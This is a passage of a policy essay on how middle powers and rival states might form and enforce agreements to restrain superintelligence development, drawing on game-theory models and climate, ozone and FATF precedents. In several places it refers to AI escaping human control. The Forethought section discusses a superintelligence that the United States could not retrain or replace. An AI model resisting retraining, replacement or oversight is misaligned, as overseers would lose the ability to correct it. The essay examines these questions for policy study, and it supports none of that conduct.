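A critic of the proposal objected that the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time until leaving looked attractive, without having to fight the whole coalition. China has ways of doing the same. The drafters agreed that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, but thought the main protection would be the members' own conviction. Bribes and threats would not easily sway a government that believed even the best outcome of the race was its own absorption by an American superpower.

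Heavy exit penalties might keep members in, but they would also discourage governments from joining. Whether conviction would keep members in is harder to assess. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that more than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits. That is real support, but those legislators do not decide what their governments would do under threat of an American embargo.

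Recent experience suggests that Washington can divide its partners. In *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, Nagy examines why Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to resist Trump's tariff threats together. He describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the four would have been stronger as a group, but each had reason to make its own deal, especially if it expected the others to do so.

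During the most acute phase of the Greenland crisis, by contrast, NATO allies stayed united against the United States and publicly considered retaliating, as an article in Lawfare recounts. This may be partly because the EU sets tariffs for all its members, so Washington cannot offer Germany a separate trade deal. Allies also unite more easily against a threat to one member's territory than over a disputed forecast about AI. The EU's unity on trade would help less with chips, because member governments issue their own export licences. When Washington wanted limits on exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, it negotiated with the Dutch government.

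Small qualifying groups would be especially vulnerable to withdrawals. If any one of the seven countries in the G7-plus-India group left, the rest would fall below the GDP threshold. Under the Vienna Convention, the treaty would not end for that reason alone unless its text said so, but the remaining members would have to sustain the same sanctions with a smaller combined economy. A group made up of the EU, India, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would stay above both thresholds if any one country left, but with 37 countries it would not be small.

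The penalties might also come too late. The same critic argued that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive power. The drafters largely agreed, and said they had included a right of self-defence for this reason. They thought embargoes could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. But Canada and India seem unlikely to threaten to bomb an American data centre, and Washington seems even less likely to believe them if they did. The economic penalties are more plausible, but they would probably have to begin before either superpower thought it was close to winning.

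### What officials and experts said in Ottawa

In June 2026, AI policy specialists from several government-linked organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the discussion but doesn't name most of the speakers, because the organisers let journalists report what people said but not who said it. Participants wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority separate from both the United States and China to oversee AI companies.

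If Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, one policy adviser said, "nothing would happen". The adviser argued for building a coalition because Canada lacked the leverage to make such a demand alone. Carney had called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos that January, but the adviser thought little had come of it.

Another speaker, who had recently returned from California, said that staff at several leading AI companies did not trust the American government to act in good faith, so they wanted middle powers to step in. This anonymous account of private conversations is weak evidence of how common the view is. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who oversees the *International AI Safety Report*, said on the record that Canada and its allies had a lot to lose if others used AI unsafely or used it to dominate them economically.

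The participants wanted limits on AI companies, but BetaKit does not report anyone proposing embargoes or a right of self-defence. Many of them hoped Carney would lead an independent group, but at the G7 summit that week he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, so he seemed open to joining an American one. That month, Miotti, who co-wrote the model behind the middle-power agreement, also asked the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement with other countries.

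### Bargaining with the United States instead

Forethought, a research organisation, has given middle powers nearly the opposite advice. In a 2026 article it predicts that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that other countries will be left far behind unless they act. But the United States needs chips and equipment from its allies to stay ahead of China. Forethought thinks allies should keep supplying both and demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

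Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI produces little without factories, skilled workers and established businesses, most of which are outside the United States, so the owners of those factories and businesses could receive much of the gain. Forethought suggests that middle powers host data centres, invest in American AI companies and support US foreign policy, so that the United States would lose more by cutting them off. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June shows why middle powers would want guaranteed access.

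The bargain depends on middle powers being willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them access, and even to sell China the chips and machines they now deny it. Forethought admits that this is far from anything governments currently consider. Later, allies might ask for switches that let them disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. They could also demand that any superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere in their affairs. For that guarantee to hold, the United States would have to be unable to retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently giving up some political and military power to an AI. Forethought recognises that Americans might find this insane.

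Others recommend bargaining for more ordinary reasons. The Toda Peace Institute's *What can middle powers do when the rules based order is disrupted* (2026), a paper on foreign policy in general, says coalitions among middle powers would probably produce inertia and more chaos. It advises middle powers to use their influence in Washington while they wait for American politics to recover. Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength by becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project.

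Bargaining for access to American models requires less of everyone. A single government can begin it, and the United States could grant access without slowing its own companies. But it leaves middle powers open to the same divide-and-rule tactics, since Washington could give Japan a better deal than Canada. It would also use up the influence that a coalition would need. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold ASML's machines to get either access or a halt in training, but it would struggle to get both at once.

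Forethought would have middle powers first demand a pause or slowdown if the United States seemed about to achieve global dominance, though it expects Washington to refuse if American leaders think the risk of losing control is low. By then, middle powers would have spent years supplying the chips for the systems they wanted to stop, and their influence would be shrinking as the American lead grew. A government that mainly fears exclusion may accept the risk of waiting, but one that expects any superintelligence to escape human control has much less reason to, because guaranteed access to such a system would not protect it.

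## How large a coalition can survive free-riding

Allied democracies, the two leading powers and a group of middle powers would all be tempted to free-ride on each other. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution. Their best-known result comes from Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which found that when many countries share a resource, treaties without an outside enforcer can do little better than no cooperation at all.

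### Barrett's model in its simplest form

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a later version that needs only arithmetic. Applied to AI, it has N identical states, each of which chooses whether to restrain its AI development. A state that does so loses c and provides a benefit of b to every state, including itself.

Suppose that b is less than c, so no state would hold back alone, and that c is less than Nb, so every state would be better off if all of them held back. If k states hold back, each of them gets kb − c, and each of the others gets kb. An outsider therefore always gets c more than a member.

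The k members of a coalition decide together whether to hold back, and they do so only if kb is more than c, since otherwise they would gain nothing. The stable coalition has the smallest k that meets this condition. If one member leaves, the rest are too few to gain from holding back, so they stop, and the one that left loses what it was gaining. No outsider wants to join, because it would give up c and gain only b in return.

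Any larger coalition is unstable, because a member that leaves saves c and loses only b, while the others still find it worthwhile to continue.

With 20 states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, four states join. Three would not, because each would give up 3.5 and get back only 3. The four members gain 0.5 each and the 16 outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 66. If all 20 joined, each would gain 16.5, for a total of 330.

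Now raise the cost to 15.5. Sixteen states join, which sounds like a great improvement, but there is much less to win.

| | Cost of 3.5 | Cost of 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| States in the stable coalition | 4 | 16 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain to each outsider | 4 | 16 |
| Total gain | 66 | 72 |
| Total gain if all 20 took part | 330 | 90 |

Quadrupling the membership adds only 6 to the total. The coalition is larger because each state gives up so much through restraint that at least 16 must take part to break even, and that sacrifice also reduces the value of full cooperation. In Barrett's extreme case, with 150 states, b = 1 and c = 149, all 150 can sustain the treaty because 149 would only break even, but each gains just 1.

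So in this model, large coalitions hold mainly where there is little to gain from cooperating. Barrett uses this to explain why nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Banning those chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no other country did. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it, but it did not require the largest producers to act against their own interests.

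### Why the members cannot just threaten to quit

An obvious remedy is for all 20 states to sign a treaty under which everyone resumes if anyone leaves. A state that left would then lose its 16.5, so none would leave. A minimum participation clause set at 20 would have much the same effect.

Barrett replies that the threat isn't believable. If one state left, the other 19 would gain 15.5 each by continuing to restrain themselves and nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would talk it over and carry on. A state thinking of leaving can foresee this. With four members the threat is believable, because the three that remained would do better to stop restraining themselves.

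How large a coalition can survive depends on what a government expects the others to do after it leaves. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review three decades of research and trace its opposite conclusions to different assumptions about this. Economists who assume that the other members stay typically find stable coalitions of two or three countries, and at most four in a common version of the model with quadratic costs and benefits. Those who assume that any departure destroys the agreement find that every country can belong.

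Neither assumption is very realistic. Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate assumption, which the economists Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis used in 2006, that a state thinks through the whole chain of reactions before it moves. Under this assumption, a coalition of eight now holds in the 20-state example with a cost of 3.5. If one member left, others would follow until four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 4 as an outsider instead of 4.5 as a member. Coalitions of 12, 16 and 20 hold for the same reason. A state that left the full coalition would expect three more to follow, and would end up with 16 instead of 16.5.

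That margin is thin, and the result requires 20 governments to make the same forecast about each other. But it shows that the "at most four" limit depends on assuming that governments look only one step ahead.

Barrett's models also assume that everyone can see who is holding back. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes staying out of a treaty from joining and then cheating, and notes that most models cover only one. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from leaving will also deter cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. The argument works for a coal plant with a visible chimney but less well for a training run in an undeclared data centre, because a member that cheats in secret keeps the benefit of the others' restraint until they notice.

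### Where AI differs from pollution

Most states have no frontier developers to restrain, so joining requires little of them and adds little to anyone's safety today. Grabisch and colleagues report a similar climate finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, who allowed for differences between countries. Large stable coalitions appeared only when they included countries that contributed little, so membership grew without much effect on emissions.

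The number of states that matters may be as low as two, and in Barrett's model a coalition of two can survive free-riding. A cooperation problem arises only if the cost of restraint lies between b and 2b, so the smallest worthwhile coalition always includes both states. If either leaves, the other stops restraining itself. This is an advantage of starting with the United States and China, but it lasts only until a third state can train dangerous systems. If the first two still gain by holding back without the third, the third will stay out and benefit from their restraint.

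AI also differs from pollution in how much harm a state does to itself. A country that burns more coal suffers only a small share of the damage, but one that loses control of a superintelligent system could be the first to be harmed. A government that believed this would expect to gain more from restraint than it gave up, so it would hold back without a treaty, much as industrial countries would have banned ozone-damaging chemicals without one. A government that expects to keep control still faces the ordinary free-rider problem.

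In Barrett's model, an outsider benefits from the members' restraint without harming them. But an outsider that kept developing AI might overtake the members and then dominate them, as defenders of a democratic lead fear.

This fear can hold a full coalition together. Suppose there are still 20 states, with b = 1 and c = 3.5, but whenever any state stays out, each member also loses 16 because it may be overtaken. If one state left, the other 19 would each get 19 − 3.5 − 16 = −0.5, so they would give up the agreement and start racing again. No partial coalition is worth having, but the full coalition holds because the threat to resume racing, which failed before, is now believable.

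The fear of being overtaken therefore rules out the coalition of four and makes the universal one easier to keep together. This assumes that the other members notice a departure in time to catch up. If a member could build an unbeatable lead before they responded, it would have a strong incentive to leave.

In weakest-link problems, free-riding is mild when the states are alike. If no state is safe unless all 20 hold back, a state that defects destroys its own safety along with everyone else's, so each is willing to hold back as long as the rest do. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* finds that identical states need no coordinated policy.

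Agreement is harder when states differ. Suppose safety is worth 20 to each of 20 states and costs 19 of them 3.5 each, but costs the last one 25 because AI is a large part of its economy. That state will refuse, and everyone gets nothing. The other 19 would still gain if they covered its shortfall of 5, at about 0.26 each. The same study finds that agreements among unequal states fail without such payments, but that with them even a coalition of all states can be stable. It also finds, in a qualification much like Barrett's, that the kinds of inequality that make agreements stable tend to be the ones where cooperation achieves little.

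### Joining or racing

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models a choice between an agreement and a race. The guarantees are security processors attached to AI chips. They would let an owner prove how the chips had been used, or would stop the chips from breaking agreed rules. The model has two players, either major powers or blocs, and leaves out free-riding. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement and both sides race.

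The value of an agreement that both sides keep is set at 1. Winning the race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in such a catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first would go on to win. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In one example, Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that values every extra bit of territory and resources equally, for which winning might be worth 2 to 10, and one that mostly wants to keep what it has. For the 10%, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because they reason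 that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous.

With those values, the agreement holds unless the violator has a better than 74% chance of winning the race. If inspectors catch violations quickly, the two sides start roughly level and the violator's chance is close to 50%, so the agreement is comfortably stable.

Getting a leading state to join in the first place is harder. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join, given plausible values. With their own sample values, it would not. They value winning at 1.5 and put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90%, so racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 from the agreement. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or above 37.5% if it valued winning at 2. The state behind would readily join, since its 20% chance of winning makes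 the race worth only 0.27 to it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. In the 80% case, the concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by just over 8%. Because the United States leads in computing power, it is more likely than China to think it holds the 80% position, so China would probably have to offer concessions.

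The method of enforcement also affects the odds. If the chips only report how they have been used, a violator gets little head start, but both sides still own many unrestricted chips that they could switch to a race overnight. If the chips block forbidden training, breaking out is harder, but a state that got around the block would be racing a rival whose chips were still locked.

Aarne and Petrie concede that the model is unrealistic in treating defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat, and accounting for this makes racing more attractive. The model also leaves out any third state that could stay outside the agreement and profit while the other two complied. It is a good guide to whether two rivals would keep a bargain, but is of little use for a coalition of 20 states.

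### Is the race a trust dilemma?

If winning were worth no more than a secure peace, U(W) would be 1, and the agreement would hold for almost any odds. Katzke and Futerman describe this situation when they call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would gladly stop racing if it trusted the other to stop too. They argue that a race threatens a state's survival through war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

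In one illustration, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold depends on the illustrative numbers. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one in two.

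Katzke and Futerman give a case in which a rational state races to build superintelligence even though it is afraid of it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. The United States will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An inspection system that cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if no one became more altruistic or more afraid.

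Fear of catastrophe is not enough by itself to stop states from racing to build AGI. In a 2025 model by Tan, summarised in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), an unsafe system does equal harm to the state that built it and the state that came second. The expected harm therefore cancels out when a government compares going first with going second. States can then race even though each expects to lose by it, and Tan calls this set of cases the "Suicide Region".

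Suppose two sides are competing to build a system, and the winner takes a prize worth 20. Building the system costs 8 and succeeds safely 80% of the time. Otherwise, both sides lose 100. The expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8, or −12, for going first and −20 for going second. A government that is sure someone will build the system should therefore try to build it first, even though both sides would get zero if nobody built it.

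In this range, Tan's result agrees with Katzke and Futerman, although it appears to refute them. A government that would get 0 from holding back and −12 from building would hold back if its rival did too. If the prize is above 35, building is the better choice even when nobody else is trying to build, so the trust dilemma becomes an ordinary race and reassurance no longer helps.

So the argument for a trust dilemma assumes that governments mainly want to be safe. Anthropic's essays and the Trump administration's statements treat a lasting American lead as valuable in itself, and a government with that view puts U(W) well above 1.

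### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger line

Free-riding might also disappear if every country knew exactly how much restraint would prevent disaster. In Barrett's (2013) model, from *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, if a known threshold separates safety from catastrophe and the catastrophe is bad enough, each country can see that its own withdrawal would cause it. A treaty then only has to set each country's share of the restraint, and all countries can belong. Without the threshold, the coalition in his model falls back to three countries.

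In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. The students also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could finish in debt. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

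In half of the 40 groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other 20, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had contributed.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one student gave much less than pledged. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the loss. Their members had pledged slightly more than those in the other groups, nearly 16 chips each, but gave about half that. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, had no significant effect.

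The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and the others have given 135, a student who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the risk of missing it by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 that every chip pays each student, that extra chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer, but an expensive one costs €1. It is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they would all gain if everyone bought more, but each has an incentive to free-ride.

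Cooperation should therefore survive if the range is narrow enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated a maximum width of 15.8 chips. They then ran the game with 500 students and five ranges.

| Threshold | Groups that removed all risk of the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
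| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 game, where the margin of error was about 3% either way, the six other groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was 140 to 160, a margin of about 7% either way, every group suffered the loss.

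The players were students playing for a few euros, while governments have longer to negotiate and can punish each other. Communication seems to matter a good deal. Barrett describes an earlier experiment with a known threshold in which half the groups failed, which he attributes to a rule against communication. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that groups did better when players signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

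### Which case AI resembles

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a system that people cannot control. MIRI's draft treaty and the EU's AI Act set different thresholds, and better algorithms keep changing how much compute is dangerous. Governments also disagree about how likely each possible threshold is, and the same study of threshold uncertainty found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know these probabilities. This evidence suggests that AI is close to the 100-to-200 game, so governments will probably sign ambitious declarations and then do much less.

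A treaty can set an exact cap without anyone knowing where the danger starts. A student who left the pool one chip short of 150 brought on the loss immediately, but a developer who trained a model 1% above a legal cap would probably notice nothing. The other parties would therefore have to enforce the cap by threatening to end the agreement after any breach, and they may be as unwilling to carry out that threat as Barrett's 19 remaining states.

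In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, however, the tolerable range of uncertainty widens in proportion to the possible loss. Had the students stood to lose €95 instead of €15, they would have had no financial reason to hold back, even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200. Human extinction is a far larger loss relative to the cost of a pause, so a government that believed in that risk could rationally cooperate despite enormous uncertainty about where the threshold is.

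In these games, the group had a definite target because everyone knew that 200 chips would be enough. But Barrett's theory suggests that when the risk falls gradually, with no point of complete safety, coordination normally collapses however bad the catastrophe would be. MIRI's drafters would say that a ban on all large training runs comes close to a safe point, but they also propose restricting research because they expect that point to move.

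*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain danger threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. Warning signs could narrow the range where the threshold might lie, but Barrett and Dannenberg caution that in climate science such signs may reduce the uncertainty too little and arrive too late to act on. AI developers can test for dangerous abilities before release, though a test that finds an ability only after training would also come late for a treaty that limits training.

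### What would settle the disagreement

Governments could test how quickly inspectors would catch a secret training run by holding an exercise in which one team hides a run and another looks for it. If detection took weeks, a violator's chance of winning would stay near even, and Aarne and Petrie's agreement would hold for most plausible values. If it took a year, a state could secure its lead before being caught, and the case for a two-power treaty would be much weaker.

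Tests of whether people can keep control of the most capable systems would also help, if both Washington and Beijing believed the results. The argument holds even if neither government becomes certain of disaster. A leader that has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5 would change its mind at a risk somewhere between 10% and 20%. Few governments have published any such estimate.

Whether Barrett's small coalition is enough depends on how many states could train a dangerous system without imported chips or stolen weights. If the number stays at two, both have reason to stay in, and the small coalition is enough. If it rises to ten, the members will need a way to penalize states that stay out. In the 20-state example with a cost of 3.5, a penalty of just over 2.5 on each outsider would hold a coalition of any size together, if the members were willing to impose it.

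How much a government wants to win is harder to discover, because a government seeking dominance would have every reason to say it only wanted to be safe. Its response to an offer would be more informative than its speeches. A leading state that turned down an agreement with fast, reliable inspection and generous concessions would show that it did not see the race as a trust dilemma.

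## Whether benefits and penalties can bring outsiders in

In the 20-state example with a cost of 3.5, an outsider saves 2.5 by not joining. The members have to impose a penalty larger than 2.5 to get it to join, and a small club may not be able to.

### Tipping points and minimum participation clauses

Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.25 on every outsider without any loss to itself. Four members can impose a combined penalty of only 1 on an outsider, which is too little to make it join. An outsider does better by joining only once more than ten states are members.

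| Members already in | Outsider's gain if it stays out | Its gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 8.25 | 8.5 |
| 19 | 14.25 | 16.5 |

A club of four therefore stays at four. A club of five to ten shrinks back to four, because each member would rather face the penalties than hold back. A club of eleven attracts a twelfth member, which adds its own penalty to the pressure on the remaining eight, and the club grows until all 20 are in. A club's tipping point is the number of members beyond which it grows by itself.

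Penalties reduce the total gain when a club is too small to bring outsiders in. The club of four penalizes each of the 16 outsiders by 1 and recruits none of them, so the total gain to all 20 states falls from 66 to 50.

A minimum participation clause can get a club past its tipping point. If the treaty and its penalties take effect only when 12 states have ratified, the first few to ratify give up nothing while they wait for the rest. A threshold of 11 would be barely enough, since a member of a club of 11 loses nothing by leaving. Barrett doubted a clause requiring all 20 states because, if one left, the other 19 would rather carry on than end the treaty. The 12-state clause doesn't depend on a threat to end the treaty, because once 12 states are in, each does better by staying even if the other 11 would carry on without it.

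When states differ in size, an entry-into-force clause also has to measure their share of the activity being regulated. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. The middle-power plan sets its 20% thresholds for a similar reason. An AI treaty could count computing power, but by Epoch AI's October estimate, all countries other than the United States together have only 28% of it, so any higher threshold would give the United States a veto. A threshold based on the supply of chipmaking machines would give the Netherlands a veto.

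### When penalties also hurt the members

Most penalties cost the state that imposes them something, if only lost sales. Suppose a member loses 0.1 for each penalty of 0.25 it imposes. Four members would each lose 1.6 by penalising 16 outsiders, which is more than the 0.5 they gain from the agreement, so nobody would take the threat seriously. A state would gain by joining only once 13 states were members. The loss from imposing penalties shrinks as more states join and reaches zero once every state has joined, so the early members bear most of the cost.

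Members can also free-ride on each other's enforcement. In a club of 15, each member could save 0.5 by leaving the other 14 to penalise the five outsiders. The club can prevent this by treating any member that won't impose the penalties as an outsider, so that saving 0.5 would bring penalties of 3.5.

### Tariffs in climate club models

A tariff is one penalty that may cost the country imposing it nothing. When a large importer taxes foreign goods, some foreign sellers cut their prices to keep the business, so a small tariff can leave the importing country better off. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) bases a proposal on this effect. Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' connection to carbon.

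Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at four carbon prices and at tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. A 2% tariff was enough when the carbon price was $12.50 or $25 a tonne. At $50, a 2% tariff produced only shifting groups of about three regions, but a 5% tariff nearly achieved the target. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in.

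In one of his examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the club charged outsiders a 4% tariff. Avoiding that tariff accounts for $15.6 billion of the change, and the trade gains from charging it to the countries still outside account for $36.7 billion. Once every country has joined, those gains disappear and only the threat of penalties keeps members in.

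The club's failure at a carbon price of $100 matters more for AI. Cutting emissions gets much more expensive as the carbon price rises, but being shut out of the club costs a country the same whatever the club demands of its members. Similarly, the threat of losing chip imports might persuade a government to license its data centres but fall far short of persuading it to halt frontier training.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed for retaliatory tariffs. They also looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. That price depends on which countries start the club.

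| Founders | Highest carbon price with everyone in | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 a tonne | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 a tonne | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a tonne | 28.0% | 68% |

The EU–US club grows as the 20-state example would suggest. Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Their membership makes it costlier for others to stay out. China joins late, and Australia and India join last. These are steps in a calculation, so they don't show how many years the process would take. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that leaving damages a country's reputation, and that the damage increases as the club grows. This helps keep members in.

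They compared the club with carbon border taxes, which charge for the emissions behind each imported product whether or not the exporting country has joined an agreement. If every country set the carbon tax that suited it best, global emissions would fall by 5.4%. Adding border taxes would raise the reduction to 6.6%, closing only 3.4% of the gap between what countries do alone and the best they could do together. The club percentages in the table start from existing policies, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large. Border taxes do so little partly because most industrial emissions come from goods that are never exported.

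The same distinction applies to proposals for AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that foreign developers could sell to the democracies if their products met the democracies' safety standards. That would give exporters a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't cover models that companies train and use at home. A club that penalises the whole country gives its government a reason to regulate both exports and models used at home.

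### A club with an easier second tier

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) describes a club that requires less of outsiders than of its first tier. The United States and the EU form that tier and set a high carbon price. Every other country has to charge at least 43% of that price or face tariffs. Iverson chose that fraction as the most the first tier could demand without starting a trade war, so the result depends on his assumptions about when countries retaliate.

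Iverson's tiered club achieves 32% of the ideal cut in emissions, compared with 7% if every country acts alone. An ordinary US–EU club achieves 9%, but only because Iverson assumes that it recruits nobody, whereas in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model the same two founders recruit the whole world. The founders cut more in the tiered club because second-tier countries have to match part of those cuts. Iverson expects some people to call this "neocolonial bullying", but argues that second-tier countries gain the most because they get a safer climate at a lower cost.

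A tiered AI agreement could ask countries without frontier developers only to report large data centres and refuse to host unlicensed training. Lighter obligations may work less well for AI than for climate, because a country that does 43% as much to cut carbon still helps, while one that allows training runs somewhat larger than the safe limit may not help at all.

Governments have formed many climate clubs that are easy to join, but they have been unwilling to start the kind that performs well in the models. *Climate club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications, found no climate club that uses tariffs. Most existing clubs share knowledge and give technical advice. The G7's Climate Club has grown from seven members to 46, with Germany recruiting poorer countries to make it more representative. Unger also cites a finding that most members of an alliance for giving up coal either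 had no coal power when they joined or had nearly phased it out.

### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol penalised outsiders. Its parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993, according to the treaty text in UNEP's *Article 4*. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. They promised not to subsidise exports of equipment that would help an outsider make the chemicals.

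The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that another rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The treaty capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to phase them out, as well as money and technical help. Industrial countries could produce up to 15% above their own limits to supply these countries, so that they would not need to build factories for a product the treaty would soon ban. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and every UN member state has since joined.

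The treaty combined penalties, money and patience, so it is hard to say how much the trade bans achieved alone. Brack found that some negotiators mainly wanted the bans to get countries to join, while others mainly wanted to stop the industry from moving to countries outside the treaty and saw extra members as a side effect. Likewise, a chip ban could stop developers from moving to a country even if it didn't persuade that country to join.

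The treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste have similar rules. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for the negotiators of a plastics treaty, discusses them alongside the Montreal Protocol.

The ozone treaty also had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said that substitutes could be on sale in large quantities within five years. A country that stayed out of the treaty would therefore be left with an obsolete product and lose the export markets for it. Countries outside a limit on frontier AI would instead keep developing the more valuable technology.

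Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that had not joined could be exempted from the trade bans if it had reported its data and the parties found that it was fully complying with the controls. An AI agreement with the same rule could let a country keep buying chips without joining an organisation led by a rival, as long as inspectors could confirm that it was following the limits. The rule would also make it harder to argue that the club's real purpose was to hold other countries back.

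### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) pressures outsiders without a treaty or a tariff. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it still has only about 40 members. It writes standards for every country, checks whether governments meet them, and publicly names those that fall short. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they have promised to fix them, and puts the worst cases on a "black list".

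Banks do much of the enforcing. A bank that handles money from a country listed by the Financial Action Task Force faces more checks and more legal risk, so it may charge more or refuse the business. Members therefore don't have to agree on a new punishment each time, and the listed country bears most of the cost. In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 places as uncooperative, none of them members, and by late 2006 it had removed them all from that list. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on the grey list and left it in 2024 after stepping up its enforcement.

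Getting off an FATF list can be easier than stopping money laundering, because a government can pass the right laws and then neglect them. The FATF therefore also judges whether the laws work. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that FATF assessors look for 11 practical results. Listing also has little effect on countries with few financial links left to lose. Iran and North Korea, for example, have been on the black list for years without meeting the standards.

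The Financial Action Task Force is good evidence that a small club can change the behavior of outsiders who had no say in its rules. It stopped being a group of allies when China joined in 2007. But its power comes from how much of the world's money passes through banks in its members' territory. A list of countries with poor AI supervision would matter only if chipmakers, cloud companies or investors had to act on it, and if the listed countries couldn't get chips, computing power or investment elsewhere.

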